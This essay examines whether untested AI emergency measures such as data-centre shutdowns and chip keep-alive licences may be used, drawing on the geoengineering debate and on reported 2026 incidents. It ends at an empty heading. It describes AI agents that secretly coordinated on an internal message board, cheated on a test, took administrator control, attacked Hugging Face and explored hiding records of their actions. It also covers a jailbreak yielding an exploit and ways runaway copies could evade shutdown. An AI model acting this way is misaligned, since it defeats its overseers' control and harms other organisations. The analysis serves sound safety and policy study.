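# Whether unverified AI safety measures may be deployed in a perceived emergency

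## The question and the climate debate it comes from

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. Some of its methods run all the time, such as chatbot filters. Others are for emergencies, and let people switch a system off, cut it from the network or take it out of use. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) described several companies working on such emergency measures, and added that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. In an emergency, someone in charge may believe that an AI catastrophe is close and that only one measure looks promising, even though nobody has tested it properly and it may do grave harm of its own. Engineering alone will not settle the ethical question of whether it is right to use that measure because everything else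 looks worse.

In a hypothetical case, copies of an AI model are running on servers outside its developer's control and attacking computer networks. The authorities have a mechanism that can send a cut-off order to many data centres at once, including those that host the copies along with many other services. Nobody has used the mechanism at scale. The order might stop the attack, or it might fail because the copies have already moved or some sites do not carry it out. It might also halt hospitals and payment systems that depend on the same data centres. A proper trial would take a month, and the authorities do not think they have that long.

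Officials have already rehearsed something similar. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a crisis exercise at the research organisation RAND, in which players advised the US president on a worldwide cyberattack. The players learned only after about a week of game time that uncontrolled AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) were responsible. Many of them judged present capabilities inadequate to respond, and they favoured incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed.

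In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has proposed a legal power much like the one in the example. *Alex Sobel's amendment* to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would allow regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, in an AI emergency. Sobel said in a June 2026 Commons debate that no such power exists (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). He wanted the government to be able to act when things go wrong or when there is sufficient evidence that they will. According to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones has proposed a similar amendment in the House of Lords. A legal power to order a shutdown would not ensure that the shutdown worked.

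### Terms, and two neighbouring questions

A **safety measure** is any step people take to reduce harm from AI, such as a shutdown mechanism, a change to a model's training, or an order withdrawing a model. It is **unverified** if adequate testing has not shown both that it works and that it has no serious side effects in the conditions where people would use it. For example, an engineer who cuts off one data centre in normal conditions learns something, but does not verify an order to cut off hundreds during an attack. A measure can also be unverified in only one respect. People might be sure that the order would stop the copies of an AI model, but not know how it would affect hospitals.

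**Emergency deployment** means using a measure before the usual checks are done, on the ground that waiting is too dangerous. The emergency is a perceived one because the decision-maker believes that grave harm is imminent and that there is too little time for those checks, and may be mistaken. The **best available option** is the least bad one the decision-maker can actually take, judged on the evidence they have at the time, so it can still turn out terribly. A plan that would have been better if someone had prepared it five years ago is not available. Doing nothing and asking each data centre to search for the copies itself are both available, so the only *promising* measure is not automatically the best option.

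Whether to research or prepare a measure in advance is a different question from whether to use it. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2010), in *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, illustrates the difference with a child drowning in a pond. A passer-by who can reach the child should not stop to ask how the child got there, but someone who foresees such accidents should ask how they happen, and may conclude that the pond needs a small wall. The authorities in the data-centre example are in the passer-by's position, while a ministry with two years to spare still has time to consider prevention.

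Preparation still affects use. Gardiner notes that big projects, once begun, tend to get finished, partly because people like to justify what they have spent and partly because institutions form to promote them. He also reports a worry that research into a remedy will weaken efforts to prevent the problem, and so help to bring on the emergency that was supposed to justify the research. A government that builds a cut-off mechanism probably makes its use more likely, even though building it is not a decision to use it.

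Releasing a new AI product early is a separate case. A company that skips tests to release a model sooner also acts without verification, and it may also claim urgency. But waiting usually means losing revenue or delaying some benefit to users, and the release may add to the danger that safety measures exist to reduce. The distinction is less clear when the product is itself a defence, such as a model that hunts for the runaway copies. Such a model counts as a safety measure if its actual purpose is to reduce harm from AI. That purpose needs scrutiny, since a company has an obvious motive to describe an ordinary launch as a safety measure.

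### Solar radiation management

Philosophers worked out most of the relevant arguments in the climate debate over solar radiation management, which means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. The main version debated would put sulphate particles into the stratosphere, the atmospheric layer above most weather. Volcanoes already do this. Mount Pinatubo released about 10 million tonnes of sulphur in 1991, and the Earth's surface cooled by about 0.5°C on average in the following year.

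Those figures come from the essay that revived the idea, *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections* (Crutzen, 2006). Sulphur from fossil fuels forms particles that cool the planet, but particle pollution contributes to more than 500,000 early deaths a year, according to the World Health Organization. Cleaning the air would therefore save lives but make the planet warm faster. Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist and Nobel laureate, suggested replacing the lost cooling by adding sulphur to the stratosphere. Particles stay there for one to two years, compared with about a week in the lower atmosphere, so far less sulphur is needed. He estimated that 1 to 2 million tonnes a year would be enough, which is 2 to 4 per cent of the sulphur people were already emitting, at a cost of $25 billion to $50 billion a year.

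Crutzen wanted research before any deployment, starting with computer models and then, if the results were encouraging, small tests in the atmosphere. In a news story from the time, carried by BioEd Online, he guessed that the idea would need 20 years of intensive international work before anyone could put it into effect. He still considered cutting emissions "by far the preferred way". He saw the sulphur as an "escape route" in case emissions were not cut and temperatures rose fast, and would allow its use only where there were "proven net advantages".

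People often summarize Crutzen's proposal as a last resort, which is fair, but he also required that the measure be "proven". His condition rules out deploying an unverified measure, even in an emergency. He did not address the difficult case, in which an emergency occurs before the measure has been proven.

The possible harms are serious. *Geoengineering, Agent-Regret, and the Lesser of Two Evils Argument* (Svoboda, 2015) lists drought in some regions as rainfall shifts, damage to the ozone layer, and rapid warming if the injections stop suddenly. The scheme would also leave in place the carbon dioxide that is acidifying the oceans. According to the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025), releasing particles in only one hemisphere would push the tropical rain belt towards the other and bring drought to the cooled hemisphere. Volcanic eruptions in the northern hemisphere have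 been a leading cause of drought in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. Releasing similar amounts in both hemispheres would avoid the worst of this. Sulphate might also delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole.

The Royal Society finds that if people suddenly stopped adding the particles, at least half of the warming they had hidden would return within ten years. Crutzen had counted it as an advantage that people could stop at short notice and the atmosphere would return to its prior state within a few years. That is reasonable for a brief trial, but after decades of rising emissions, stopping would not return the atmosphere to its prior state.

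In its summary of the same briefing, the Royal Society accepts that policymakers may one day judge the technique "the less bad of two bad options", though it finds the relative risks hard to quantify at present. Gardiner and Svoboda disagree about whether that judgement would be enough to justify deployment. Gardiner argued that appeals to the lesser evil are far less decisive than they seem, partly because an emergency may be a moral dilemma, in which even a defensible choice can count against the life of the person who makes it. Svoboda replied that using the technique would be permissible if it really were the best option, and that those who used it should feel agent-regret, the regret a person has about harm they cause even when they are not at fault.

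The two papers address slightly different arguments. Gardiner's mainly addresses an argument for starting *research* now, so that later generations have the option. Svoboda's addresses an argument for *deployment* in the emergency itself. He does not endorse the whole argument, because he leaves open whether solar radiation management would ever be the best option. The deployment argument is the relevant one for the data-centre example.

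### How far the comparison with AI goes

In both climate engineering and AI safety, an emergency measure can harm people who neither caused the problem nor had a say in the decision. Winds carry stratospheric particles around the globe, whoever releases them. A cut-off order might affect only one country, so the comparison is imperfect, but there are more drastic proposals. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines shutting down the global internet and setting off a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which disables electronics over a wide area. In principle, a single actor could quickly take either step.

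People also created both dangers, which raises the question of whether those who caused an emergency may claim the exemptions from normal rules that it would allow. The question applies more directly to AI, because the developers of a runaway model will probably still be in business when the emergency happens, while a climate emergency may fall on a generation that did not cause it.

The comparison needs most care on testing. The Nation's *Why Geoengineering Is ‘Untested and Untestable’* quotes the philosopher Martin Bunzl, who observes that a doctor can try a vaccine on one person without endangering anyone else, but that nobody can "tent off part of the atmosphere". On this view, the only real test is full deployment. MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011) disagreed in *Can we test geoengineering?*, concluding from climate model simulations that deployment below full scale could meaningfully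 test the climate's response within a decade. That would still be a deployment in the atmosphere everyone shares, however, and the Royal Society warns that confidently detecting an effect on surface temperature might take decades.

Data centres are easier to experiment on than the climate. An operator can disconnect one, observe the effect on a hospital that depends on it, and reconnect it. Trials on single sites would not show how hundreds of simultaneous failures add up or how the copies of the AI would react, and finding that out may require something close to real use. But much of the checking only takes time, so anyone who had that time before the emergency has a weaker excuse for not having done it.

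The climate and AI cases differ most in speed. Crutzen imagined using the escape route if warming passed 0.2°C per decade, and expected cooling to begin within about half a year. The Royal Society cites an estimate that developing the equipment and infrastructure might take a decade or more. Axios reported that at OpenAI, responders alerted to a dangerous agent must pause its activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. A climate emergency would leave time for an international conference, but whoever holds the order to cut off an AI system may have trouble reaching even a minister in time.

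An AI system might react to what people plan, whereas sulphate particles in the stratosphere behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing them. Axios described an incident in which AI agents escaped their intended controls and worked together to compromise the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Copies of a system with such abilities could move to other servers at the first sign of a shutdown, and a trial might be that sign. Against an adversary, a shutdown mechanism that passed its test in March could fail in April, and a long trial would give the copies more time to spread.

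Writers on solar radiation management have mostly imagined governments deciding whether to use it, whereas private companies build the leading AI systems and operate many of their safeguards. This difference has narrowed as private companies have entered geoengineering. DW's *Why scientists warn of privately funded geoengineering* (2026) reported that the Californian start-up Make Sunsets had released 213 balloons to earn "cooling credits" that it sells, and that Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-US company, was developing a reflective particle. Stardust has raised $75 million, according to SRM360's *Stardust Reveals Its Particles for Climate Cooling*. Hiar (2026), in *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules*, described the safety guidelines Stardust has published in a field with few official ones.

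Stardust's chief executive told DW that governments would make any decision to deploy, but an AI company that pauses its own misbehaving agents makes that decision itself. In the data-centre example, the copies are beyond the developer's reach and the authorities decide whether to give the order. However, they will probably have to ask the developer what the copies can do, and the developer has a stake in the answer.

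## When a situation counts as an emergency

Anyone who defends using an unverified measure must first claim that there is an emergency. In *Morality and Emergency* (2003), the philosopher Tom Sorell describes emergencies as situations, often unforeseen, that carry a risk of great harm and require people to act at once or decisively to avert it. He also observes that emergencies seem to relax moral inhibitions, so people feel free to use methods they would otherwise rule out. This is a good reason not to call every alarming situation an emergency.

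### What an emergency consists of

A situation is an emergency when the harm is grave, the harm is imminent, there is no time for the ordinary checks, and action has some chance of helping. As the authorities see it, the data-centre example meets all four conditions. The copies are attacking computer networks now, a proper trial would take a month, and the cut-off order might stop them.

Whether a harm is grave enough to count as an emergency depends on the risks of the measure proposed to stop it. A runaway model that posts spam does some harm, and somebody should stop it, but stopping it would not justify putting hospital systems at risk.

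Imminence is harder to define. It requires that the last good chance to prevent the harm be close, even if the harm itself comes later. A patient whose infection will kill in a month may need surgery tonight because surgery will be useless by tomorrow. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) calls one such period the self-exfiltration window, when a capable system has recently begun to operate independently but has not yet spread itself across backup infrastructure. This may be the best time to act, even if the system has not yet hurt anyone.

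Under the third condition, the authorities can skip only the checks that would take too long. They cannot run a month-long trial, but they may have an hour, which is enough time to try the order on one site or ask the largest hospitals which data centres they depend on.

*Climate emergencies do not justify engineering the climate* (2015), by Jana Sillmann and colleagues, addresses the fourth condition. It argues that existing proposals fall far short of dealing with the complex and disputed emergencies that greenhouse gases might cause. Scientists may not recognise a climate tipping point, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, until it is too late to prevent it by reflecting sunlight. Whether a change in the climate is an emergency is also partly a political judgement, and countries will disagree about it.

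Their title goes further than this argument. Cooling that came too late to save an ice sheet might still prevent lethal heatwaves, and the dispute would then have to be about side effects. But the test is a good one for AI measures too. If the copies have already moved to servers that the order cannot reach, sending it will not help, however serious the attack.

### Standing risks

A standing risk is a danger that persists with no particular deadline. A town below a volcano faces a standing risk for centuries, and an emergency when the volcano starts to erupt. The standing risk may well be more important, since over centuries it may kill more people than any single eruption, but it leaves time to test the evacuation plan.

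Much of the concern about AI is about an ongoing risk. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, argue that even a 5 per cent probability of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority. They list seven indicators to watch for, including deception and self-preserving behaviour, and find that all seven have already appeared in experiments or in use. These points do not by themselves establish an emergency. A government that accepted the 5 per cent figure would have reason to spend heavily on tested safety measures, but little reason to use an untested one immediately.

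The same authors propose six warning levels, which roughly indicate when a standing risk becomes an emergency. At level 1, the indicators appear only in research settings. Level 4 involves widespread incidents in deployed systems, evidence of strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, the means of control are fundamentally compromised and corrective measures do not work. Drastic steps reserved for level 5 may not meet the fourth condition, because by then little that anyone does will help. If any level justifies emergency measures, it is probably an earlier one, when the evidence is weaker.

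Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also expect loss of control to emerge gradually. If they are right, there may never be a moment when the danger is clearly an emergency. People who want to act could say at almost any point that the last chance is passing, and it would be hard to prove them wrong.

### Real emergencies and mistaken ones

Whether there is an emergency is a separate question from whether someone reasonably believes there is one. Three versions of the data-centre example show the difference. In the first, the authorities have good evidence that copies of a model are attacking networks, and the attack is real. In the second, they have equally good evidence, but a criminal group has forged it to provoke a shutdown. In the third, a minister reads an anonymous post about a runaway model and orders a shutdown without asking anyone to investigate.

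Moral philosophers distinguish a justification, which shows that an act was permissible, from an excuse, which concedes that the act was wrong but denies that the person deserves blame for it. In the first version, the emergency can help justify the order, provided the order is also the best available option and nothing else rules it out. In the third version, the minister has no justification. The minister is less blameworthy than a liar because the belief was sincere, but sincerity is a poor excuse here because there was time to make a phone call.

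The second version is disputed. The authorities acted permissibly if what people ought to do depends on their evidence, but wrongly, though with a full excuse, if it depends on the facts. The evidence-based view fits better with any rule meant to guide decisions, since nobody can follow a rule that depends on facts they cannot know. The dispute matters in practice because people are generally freer to resist an act that is merely excused than one that is justified. A hospital engineer who knows that the evidence is forged therefore has a stronger case for keeping the servers on if the order is only excusable.

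In a fourth possible case, the anonymous post the minister acted on happens to be true, and the order does some good by luck. The minister still deserves criticism, because someone who acts on anonymous posts will sooner or later shut down hospitals needlessly.

The more harm a mistake would do, the more evidence someone needs before they can reasonably act on a belief. An engineer can pause one experiment on a hunch but needs much stronger evidence to cut off a country's data centres.

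### How often an alarm is true

Even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms when true emergencies are rare. Suppose 1 incident in 1,000 is a true emergency, and a monitor catches 95 per cent of these and raises false alarms on 2 per cent of the rest. Among 100,000 incidents, it will catch 95 of the 100 true emergencies and raise 1,998 false alarms on the other 99,900 incidents. So only 95 of its 2,093 alarms, about 4.5 per cent, are true.

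This alarm raises the chance of an emergency from 0.1 per cent to 4.5 per cent. An emergency is still unlikely, but that chance can be enough to act on. If the only choice is between acting and ignoring the alarm, acting is worthwhile when the harm it would prevent in a true emergency is more than about 21 times the harm it would do in a false alarm. Pausing an experiment probably meets this condition easily, but an order that may halt hospitals might not.

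Requiring a second monitor to confirm an alarm greatly reduces false alarms. If the second monitor is just as accurate as the first and makes its errors independently, an incident that sets off both is a true emergency about 69 per cent of the time. However, only about 90 per cent of true emergencies will set off both. Independence is also a large assumption, because two monitors that use the same logs will often make the same mistakes, and one forged log could set off both.

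The chance that an alarm is true depends on the context as well as the monitor. If investigators already know that a model has escaped, perhaps 1 suspicious incident in 20 is a true emergency, and a single alarm from the same monitor would be true about 71 per cent of the time. All of these numbers are invented. No one can measure how well a monitor catches AI catastrophes, because none has happened, so estimates must come from simulations and lesser incidents.

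### When any one of several actors can act

The arithmetic so far assumes a single decision-maker. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg examined what happens with several in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, twenty countries can each cool the planet with sulphate particles, and each considers whether it should. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits outweigh the harms and releases the particles.

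The country that acts need not be selfish or careless. Every country's estimate of the benefit of acting contains some error, and the country most likely to act is the one that overestimates the benefit most. Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

Suppose five actors can each take a harmful action alone, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it good. The chance that all five refrain is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one acts is about 41 per cent. With 20 actors, that chance rises to about 88 per cent.

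Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose three ways for actors in this position to make themselves less likely to act alone. First, they can talk to one another and pool their evidence before acting. Second, if they cannot talk, each can set a higher bar for acting, because its decision makes a difference only when all the others have held back, which is some evidence that the act is a bad idea. In the five-actor case, each would have to cut its error rate from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent to bring the group's back down to 10 per cent. Third, they can defer to the group, for instance by accepting a majority vote even when they think the majority is mistaken. If at least three of the five must agree, the harmful act happens less than 1 per cent of the time.

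One objection is that dissenters have often been right. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg acknowledge that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals whom most of their contemporaries opposed, and that it is not clear that history would have gone better if everyone had followed their principle. Another objection is that other governments' inaction may not reflect a judgment about the evidence. If four governments have studied the evidence and decided against a shutdown, the fifth should take that seriously, but if they have not looked, or are each waiting for someone else to go first, their inaction is almost no evidence against one. The 41 per cent figure also depends on the governments making independent errors. Five governments that rely on the same intelligence report will tend to be wrong together, which makes the curse weaker and a vote less useful.

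Consultation takes time, which makes it harder in an emergency. Requiring one other actor to agree is a fairly good compromise. It cuts the chance of the harmful act from 41 per cent to about 8 per cent and may need only one phone call.

Requiring unanimity guards against rash shutdowns, but it can also prevent a shutdown that would have ended an emergency. If all five actors must agree before anyone uses a measure that is needed, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it, they will fail to use it 41 per cent of the time.

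### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the incident to May, when agents began leaving notes for one another on Artifactory, an internal service meant to supply them with software. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders linked the scanning to the hacking test and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

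Hacking tests produce activity that looks like hacking, so people who oversee them probably see many false alarms. That makes the advice understandable, though it turned out badly. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory. They took the service offline and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another.

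Agents reached the internet the next day and ran their first commands on Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. In under 13 hours they went from one compromised process to administrative access across several groups of servers. Hugging Face contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement. On 16 July it disclosed an attack by "an autonomous AI agent" without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the attack to its models on 20 July, after a separate alert about activity on its own network, and shut down the tests. The next day it publicly called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident" (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

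Hugging Face faced an emergency for a few days, and the people who could have ended it by stopping a test did not know about it. Financial Express reported that when Hugging Face tried to diagnose the intrusion with outside AI services, it was hindered by restrictions meant to prevent cyberattacks, so it used an open Chinese model instead.

Later findings made the incident look worse. Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating it (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). One of them, Greenblatt (2026), wrote in summary that about 1,200 agents had used the message board to help one another cheat on the test, and 700 had joined the attack. Another investigator, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". A warning shot is evidence about the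 ongoing risk, but the emergency was over by the time anyone described it.

The US senator Josh Hawley has accused OpenAI of knowing about the rogue behaviour and letting the tests continue. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) notes that the outside investigation did not establish when OpenAI became aware of it. OpenAI's own account shows that responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but not that they foresaw an attack on another company. OpenAI says only that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

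Under the 30-minute rule that OpenAI has since adopted, a run like the one in June, which continued because nobody had shown that it had to stop, would stop unless somebody could show in time that the alert was a false alarm. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so the whole process could take about an hour. That is fast enough for a 13-hour attack but might be too slow for a quicker one. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI also wants its monitors to be able to shut down activity automatically when the problem is serious enough.

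The rule makes sense even if most alarms are false, because pausing a test usually causes little disruption and staff can restart it. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI was judging its own system on an incident whose details it already knew. The rule would be a bad model for the data-centre order, because with a monitor like the one in the example above, more than nine in ten of the alarms that led to a shutdown would be false.

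### The order of 12 June

In this case, the US government saw an emergency where the AI company Anthropic did not. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order under export control law, which lets the government restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. The order barred all foreign nationals from using the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

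The government cited national security but gave few reasons in public. Most of what is known about its evidence comes from the company it was acting against. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm with no specific details, and that officials had given only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the technique had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models could find them too. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed to the outlet that the department had sent the letter.

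Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* later identified the trigger as a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to provide an exploit (a working means of attack). Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned an exploit. In late June, the government allowed some trusted US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned for everyone else on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

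The reversal does not show whether there had been an emergency. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported a letter in which Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks and to tell the government about malicious activity. Officials may have decided that the danger had been real and that these commitments dealt with it, or that the order had been an overreaction, and the public record is consistent with either explanation.

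If Anthropic is right that other models could do the same things, the order failed the fourth condition, because attackers could have used one of those models. Officials could have checked this claim quickly, perhaps over a weekend. Whether their belief was reasonable depends on whether they had evidence that they could not safely wait that long, and they have not shown that they did. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in playing down the danger, but it made specific claims that others could test, and by its account the letter contained none.

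### The halted roll-out in September

In late September 2026, OpenAI stopped the release of a new model after safety tests, over concerns about whether the model stayed within the tasks and permissions users gave it and accurately reported what it had done. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected responses from several academics. Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of such choices. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, also thought OpenAI was right, but noted that the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

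This stop meets few of the conditions for an emergency, though people might call it one. The company controlled the timing, so nothing forced it to act before the usual checks were complete, and those checks were the reason it stopped. Waiting was also the safe choice, whereas in an emergency waiting is dangerous. OpenAI therefore did not need to claim an emergency. The weakness of the public evidence matters much less here than it does for the June order, because a company that holds back its own product on thin evidence bears most of the loss itself.

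### Knowing which emergency it is

Hugging Face knew within days that it was under attack, but for some time it did not know who the attacker was. Crisis exercises at RAND suggest that the response can depend heavily on the attacker's identity. In the scenario by Smith and colleagues, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. If China had done it, the players considered it an act of war that called for an assertive response, including steps to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks, which the United States could hardly pursue while also confronting China.

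Players could agree that there was an emergency and still not know what to do about it. Fear of further attacks also pushed them towards more aggressive action, even when that action would itself be disruptive. They looked for "no-regret" responses, which would make sense whoever was to blame, and proposed strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. "No-regret" is too generous a label for the second proposal, because isolating a data centre that a hospital depends on could cause serious harm, even though it may be the right response under every theory of the attack.

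These were two-hour role-playing exercises, and only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, so the results are weak evidence of what a government would do. They are better evidence that informed people who accept the same facts about the harm can want opposite responses, depending on a fact that nobody has yet established.

Gruetzemacher classifies incidents in order to match responses to them. His classification covers only catastrophic cases, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. If regaining control is impossible, no response plan will help, so he recommends preventing such cases by making infrastructure more resilient. He divides the rest into accidental and adversarial incidents. An accidental incident, such as trading systems driving each other into a crash, stops once somebody disconnects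 the systems from each other. In an adversarial incident, an AI system works against the people trying to contain it.

Accidental incidents call for circuit-breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt trading when share prices plunge. Adversarial incidents call for escalation, in which people deliberately authorise each step and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. He also sorts incidents into three classes by how much disruption they warrant. A Class 0 response affects at most about one data centre. A Class 1 response, such as the cut-off order in the data-centre example, restricts important infrastructure. A Class 2 response shuts down critical infrastructure, such as power, on a large scale, harming perhaps billions of people.

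Gruetzemacher considers circuit-breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2, because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe. He wants extremely high confidence before such a step, but concedes in a note that people may be unlikely to reach it quickly. This is a serious problem for Class 2 measures, which need the most verification when there is the least time for it. Using them as a final measure, as Gruetzemacher suggests, does not solve this problem.

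His division between accidental and adversarial incidents may also be hard to apply during an incident. The Hugging Face intrusion was far too small to count as a catastrophe. Hugging Face contained it, and the steps OpenAI took a week later, such as stopping its tests, would fall under Class 0. The agents were trying to do well on a test, and nobody had set them against their overseers. But MeriTalk reports that they also explored ways to change or hide records of their actions. If responders had treated the intrusion as an accident, cut a connection and waited for it to stop, they might have missed agents looking for another connection.

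### Who benefits from the claim

Gardiner sees reason to distrust claims of emergency in general, because they are open to manipulation. People make them partly to win an exemption from the normal rules of morality, he argues, and some people will always want one. He counts self-deception as manipulation too, since people who find a rule inconvenient will look less critically at an argument that frees them from it.

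He allows that emergencies can happen, but proposes asking how likely the emergency is, whether it is the most relevant one, whether the two evils are the only options, and whether the supposedly lesser evil is still lesser once everything is counted. These questions are useful because people can put them to someone whose motives they cannot check. An official who wants to shut down data centres may be sincere or may want more power, but either way has to explain why nothing milder would work.

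But refusing to recognise an emergency can also lead to deaths. Someone who acts only when certain will never respond to a false alarm, but will miss any emergency that becomes certain only when it is too late to act. Gardiner himself quotes the writer and politician Michael Ignatieff, who says that in the hardest choices "we cannot wait for better information". In the data-centre example, if the authorities leave the hospitals connected to protect patients, and the copies really are about to disable the power grid, patients in those hospitals will die.

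People also have motives for denying emergencies. An AI company loses money when it withdraws a model, and a research team loses time when it stops a test. Gardiner's account of climate politics allows for this, because he holds that affluent generations are susceptible to weak arguments for inaction as well as for the wrong kind of action. His warning therefore supports scrutiny of everyone with a stake in the answer, including those who say that nothing is wrong, but it gives no general reason to presume that a claimed emergency is false. While the facts are unclear, whether to lean toward treating a situation as an emergency depends mostly on what the proposed measure would do if there were no emergency, and for many AI measures that is not well known.

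## What is known about measures proposed for an AI emergency

Even if the authorities in the data-centre example are right that they face an emergency, they need to know what the cut-off order would do. The order could be unverified in several ways, and the differences between them matter.

A proposed measure may have no evidence that it works, as with a program written that morning to find and delete copies of an AI. Another may have good evidence that it works but none about its side effects. Sometimes the only evidence comes from small or artificial tests, such as a drill at one site or a simulation of the outside world. Nobody can fully test some measures without using them, because the important effects appear only at full scale.

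If a measure has serious downsides and nobody knows whether it works, using it may bring all of those downsides and no benefit. Unknown side effects are a reason against using even a measure that is sure to work. If there is time, people can start with small tests and expand them. But a measure that people can test only by using it will still be unverified when an emergency begins, however long they had to prepare.

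Critics of stratospheric cooling, such as Bunzl, the philosopher whom The Nation quotes, put it in this last group, and there are two physical reasons to do so. First, when people keep adding sulphur to air that already contains particles, the existing particles grow, and larger particles cool the planet less effectively. A short trial in clean air would not reveal this. Second, ordinary variations in the weather would hide the effect of a small release. Pinatubo's eruption cooled the planet measurably, but when the Sarychev volcano released about a tenth as much sulphur dioxide in 2009, scientists could not detect a climate response. A trial large enough to give a clear answer might last a decade and disrupt rainfall over Africa and Asia.

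The effects of most AI measures are easy to distinguish from background noise, because an outage at a data centre is obvious within seconds. Most can also be tested in more intermediate steps than an intervention in the stratosphere, since an operator can disconnect ten sites for an hour and then try fifty. Only the most drastic AI measures are closely comparable to stratospheric interventions.

### Shutting down a site

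Operators can stop an AI system on their own machines by ending the program, revoking the passwords and keys it uses, disconnecting the machines from the network, or cutting the power. Ending the program disrupts little else, but an agent that has gained administrator control may be able to interfere. Cutting the power, including the backup generators, works whatever the software does but also stops everything else in the building.

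Taking machines offline is the best tested of the proposed measures, because operators do it routinely, but there is much less evidence that it solves the problem. When OpenAI shut down Artifactory in July, the agents lost their message board, but whatever had led them to look for one remained, and they reached the internet soon after the tests resumed.

A local shutdown also works only where there is someone to carry it out. Suppose copies of a model are running at 200 sites, and a shutdown order has a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at each site, independently of the others. The chance that it succeeds at all 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. One surviving copy might be enough to restart the spread, so a measure that performs very well in a single-site test could fail more often than not in the emergency.

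Restarting the servers is normally easy, but it cannot reverse a patient's death during the shutdown. It can also restart any copies of the AI left on them. To prevent this, operators would have to erase the machines and restore them from backups, but a backup made after the copies arrived may contain one.

### A keep-alive signal in chips

With a keep-alive signal, an authority can stop chips without having to get a cut-off order to them, because the chips run only while they continue to receive permission. The authority would regularly send each chip a digitally signed licence. The chip would check the signature against a key stored in its hardware and reset a timer. If the timer ran out before a new licence arrived, the chip would stop or slow down. To stop a runaway model, the authority would not renew the licences, which would also stop copies at locations nobody had found.

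If each licence lasts a week, copies could keep running for up to seven days after the authority decides to stop them, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face needed less than 13 hours. Hourly licences would stop copies soon enough, but any network failure longer than an hour could also stop chips in harmless use, including some that hospitals rely on.

Digital signatures are old and well tested, and engineers could try the rest of the mechanism on a few chips in a laboratory. Laboratory tests would not show what happens when millions of chips stop together, or whether an owner with physical access and plenty of money could disable the timer. Chips sold without the mechanism would be unaffected, and they can stay in use for years. Attackers would also have reason to target the licensing system. A thief with the signing key could keep a runaway model going, and someone who disabled the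 authority's servers could switch off everyone else's chips. Reversing the measure means sending new licences, which is quick if the network still works.

### A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse

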